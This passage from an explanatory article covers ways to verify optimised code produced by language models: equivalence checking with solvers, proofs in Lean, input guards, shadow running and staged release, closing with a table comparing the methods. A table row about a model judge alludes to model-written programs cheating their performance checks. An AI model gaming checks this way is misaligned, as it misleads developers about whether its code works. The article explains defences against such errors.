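The record for complex numbers is still 48 multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found a version with only rational coefficients, which works for real numbers without complex arithmetic. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, found a 47-multiplication method that works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

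Fewer multiplications are also possible when the order of the factors doesn't matter (ab = ba). The forum post *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points to a 1970 method that uses 46 in that case. But that method doesn't work when the entries are themselves matrices, because order matters in matrix multiplication. Programmers want to split a large matrix into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks and multiply the blocks by the same method, and the fewest multiplications known for this purpose is 48.

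Nobody has shown that 48 is the minimum, and Epoch AI thinks it probably isn't. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) checks all 4,096 equations for a family of 48-multiplication methods. For one of these methods, it also proves that any shorter method would have to replace at least 13 of the 48 terms. This rules out shortening that method through small changes, but a quite different shorter method could still exist.

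The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. A real program rounds after each step, and two methods that satisfy all the equations can have different rounding errors. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a 48-multiplication method chosen for its smaller errors. A programmer can also make a mistake when turning the tables into code.

### Equivalence checking with a solver

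Few programs reduce to a fixed list of equations, but for many short pieces of code, a tool can translate the base program P and the variant P′ into logical formulas. A solver then checks whether P′(x) differs from P(x) for any input x. If it finds such an input, it returns it. If it proves that none exists, the two programs are equivalent on every input the formulas cover.

Suppose a model replaces `x / 2` with `x >> 1` in a C program, where x is a 32-bit whole number. The shift moves the binary digits one place to the right, which halves the number and can be faster. Both forms round positive numbers down, but for x = -3, C's division rounds towards zero and gives -1, while the shift normally gives -2. A solver would return a negative odd number such as -3 as a counterexample. If the program declares that x is never negative, the solver can prove that the two forms agree for every remaining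 value without trying each one.

This approach is called *translation validation* when it checks a single rewrite rather than the compiler or model that made it. It suits language models because nobody can prove that a model will always write correct code. Alive2, a widely used tool of this kind, compares code before and after an optimisation in LLVM, a system on which many compilers are built.

Loops limit what such a tool can prove. Alive2 writes out a loop's body a fixed number of times, so a successful check covers only inputs that need no more repetitions than that. With a limit of eight, it would miss an error that first appears on the ninth repetition. The wrong count in the flag variant takes only two repetitions to appear, so a small limit would be enough to find it in an equivalent program that the tool could read.

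A proof for lists of any length needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop and stays true after every pass. Here is one for the flag variant, assuming that every number lies between 0 and 999:

The flags that are True belong to exactly the values seen so far, and `count` is the number of those flags.

The statement holds before the loop, because no value has been seen, every flag is False and `count` is 0. In each pass, if the value is new, its flag is False, so the code sets the flag to True and adds 1 to `count`. A repeated value changes nothing. So the statement still holds at the end, which means `count` is the number of different values in the list. The proof fails for [-1, 999] because the two values share a flag. Finding an invariant was easy here, but for a long program it can take an expert days.

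Floating-point arithmetic causes a different problem, since a solver that requires identical outputs will reject many harmless reorderings of additions. Proving that the outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance avoids this but is considerably harder. The formulas for floating-point arithmetic are also large, so the solver may run out of time without determining whether the programs agree.

Computer chips are often easier to check than software because a circuit has a fixed number of inputs and no unlimited loops. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's chips. Novikov and colleagues report that the change had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still worked before Google added it to the chip's design.

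### Language models that write proofs

A language model can also write the proof. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a proof with a small, trusted program, so a wrong step fails the check however convincing it looks. For example, *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (Sidebottom, 2026) uses Lean to verify a method for multiplying 3 by 3 matrices. The proof covers every number system with ordinary addition and multiplication, including those where the order of multiplication matters.

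In November 2026, researchers at Google applied formal verification to optimisation by language models. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos* (2026) describes how teams of agents based on Gemini 4 searched five problem areas for quantum algorithms that need fewer resources. The agents wrote both the programs and the proofs. Lean then checked that each program did its task and stayed within its stated resource limits.

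The programs' resource use fell by factors of 2.49 to 290, depending on the task. The largest gain was in a routine that calculates the arcsine, the inverse of the sine. For most tasks, the researchers measured resource use by multiplying the number of error-protected quantum bits by the number of times the program performs a particularly resource-intensive operation. They could calculate this from the program, so timing noise could not inflate the gains. But nobody has shown that the programs run faster on a real quantum computer, and the full simulations still need more resources than the first error-correcting machines are likely to have.

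Every published solution in that project passed Lean's check, but the success rate is unknown because Exame doesn't report how many candidates the agents couldn't prove. A developer would need that figure to judge whether the method suits ordinary software. Programs written in Anvil, Vulcan's restricted language, don't need separate safety proofs, but cache policies written in it still need testing for quality.

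A valid proof can also cover less than people assume. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed to have found the exact rate at which the cost of matrix multiplication must grow with the size of the matrices. As the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains, the written proof covers methods that use division, while the Lean version covers only methods without it. Lean can confirm the narrower claim, but people still have to check the rest. (The claimed limit would not affect the record for 4 by 4 matrices, where it requires only 12 multiplications.)

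For a faster program, the equivalent mistake would be to prove the variant correct for numbers from 0 to 999 and then use it on all whole numbers. Someone has to read the proved statement and check that it covers all the inputs the program is meant to handle.

### Guards, staged release and monitoring

If a variant is correct only on part of the intended domain, a *guard* can send all other inputs to the base program. The flag variant needs just two conditions:

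```python
def count_distinct(values):
    seen = [False] * 1000
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v < 0 or v > 999:
            return len(set(values))    # use the base program
        if not seen[v]:
            seen[v] = True
            count += 1
    return count
```

If the loop reaches a number outside the range, the function discards its work and returns the base program's answer. Otherwise, every number lies between 0 and 999, and the invariant shows that the count is right. The guarded function therefore gives the right answer for every list of whole numbers. It now returns 1 for [1000] and 2 for [-1, 999].

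The guard takes time on every list, and a number outside the range wastes the work done before it. Suppose the base program takes 10 milliseconds per list and the guarded loop takes 6. In the worst case, the unsuitable number comes last, so such a list takes 16 milliseconds. If a share q of all lists is unsuitable, the average time is

6(1 - q) + 16q = 6 + 10q milliseconds.

The guarded version is faster on average as long as fewer than 40% of the lists are unsuitable. If the guard had raised the loop's time to 11 milliseconds, the variant would not have been worth using.

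A guard helps only if it tests the property of the input that the error depends on. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel had a guard and a proper calculation to fall back on, but the guard checked the input's shape, while the error depended on negative values.

If the safe range is hard to check, as with traffic patterns for a cache, a developer can still release the variant gradually. In *shadow running*, the software runs both programs on a sample of real inputs, gives users the base program's answer and records every difference. If there are none, the developer lets the variant answer 1% of requests, then 10%, and keeps the base program ready to take over if something goes wrong.

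Shadow running provides the most realistic inputs, but rare errors take time to appear. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and the variant is wrong on one in 100,000. If shadow running compares the programs on 1% of the requests, it will find an error only once every ten days on average. A yearly calculation or a holiday rush may not occur during the trial.

Ordinary monitoring catches crashes and slow responses but not a wrong count, so some comparison with the base program should continue after the release. Schedulers need a different comparison, because nobody can observe how an unused schedule would have turned out. Operators can instead use the old rule on one group of machines and the new rule on a similar group, then compare the results. If the new rule does worse, readable code makes the cause easier to find, which Novikov and colleagues name as an advantage of AlphaEvolve's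 rule for Google's data centres.

The table lists each method, what a pass shows, and what the method requires. For `count_distinct`, the random test and the guard take a few lines of code each, so there would be little reason to skip either.

| Method | What a pass shows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out workload, used once | A limit on the failure rate for inputs like those held out | Low if recordings exist; each new check needs fresh inputs |
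| Model judge | No cheating that the model recognised | Low; one or more model calls per program |
| Generated inputs and boundary values | No failure among the inputs tried | Low; some thought about ranges and properties |
| Mutation testing | How many planted errors the tests catch | One run of the tests per planted error |
| Checking each answer | This answer is valid | A short checker that runs every time |
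| Equivalence checking with a solver | Equal outputs on all inputs, within any limit on loops | Minutes to hours for short code; may end without a result |
| Proof for all inputs | The stated claim holds on the whole stated domain | Often days of expert work, or many model calls |
| Guard with the base program as fallback | Inputs outside the stated range get the base program's answer | A check on every input, plus upkeep of two programs |
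| Shadow running and staged release | No difference seen on real inputs so far | Running both programs on a sample, for days or weeks |
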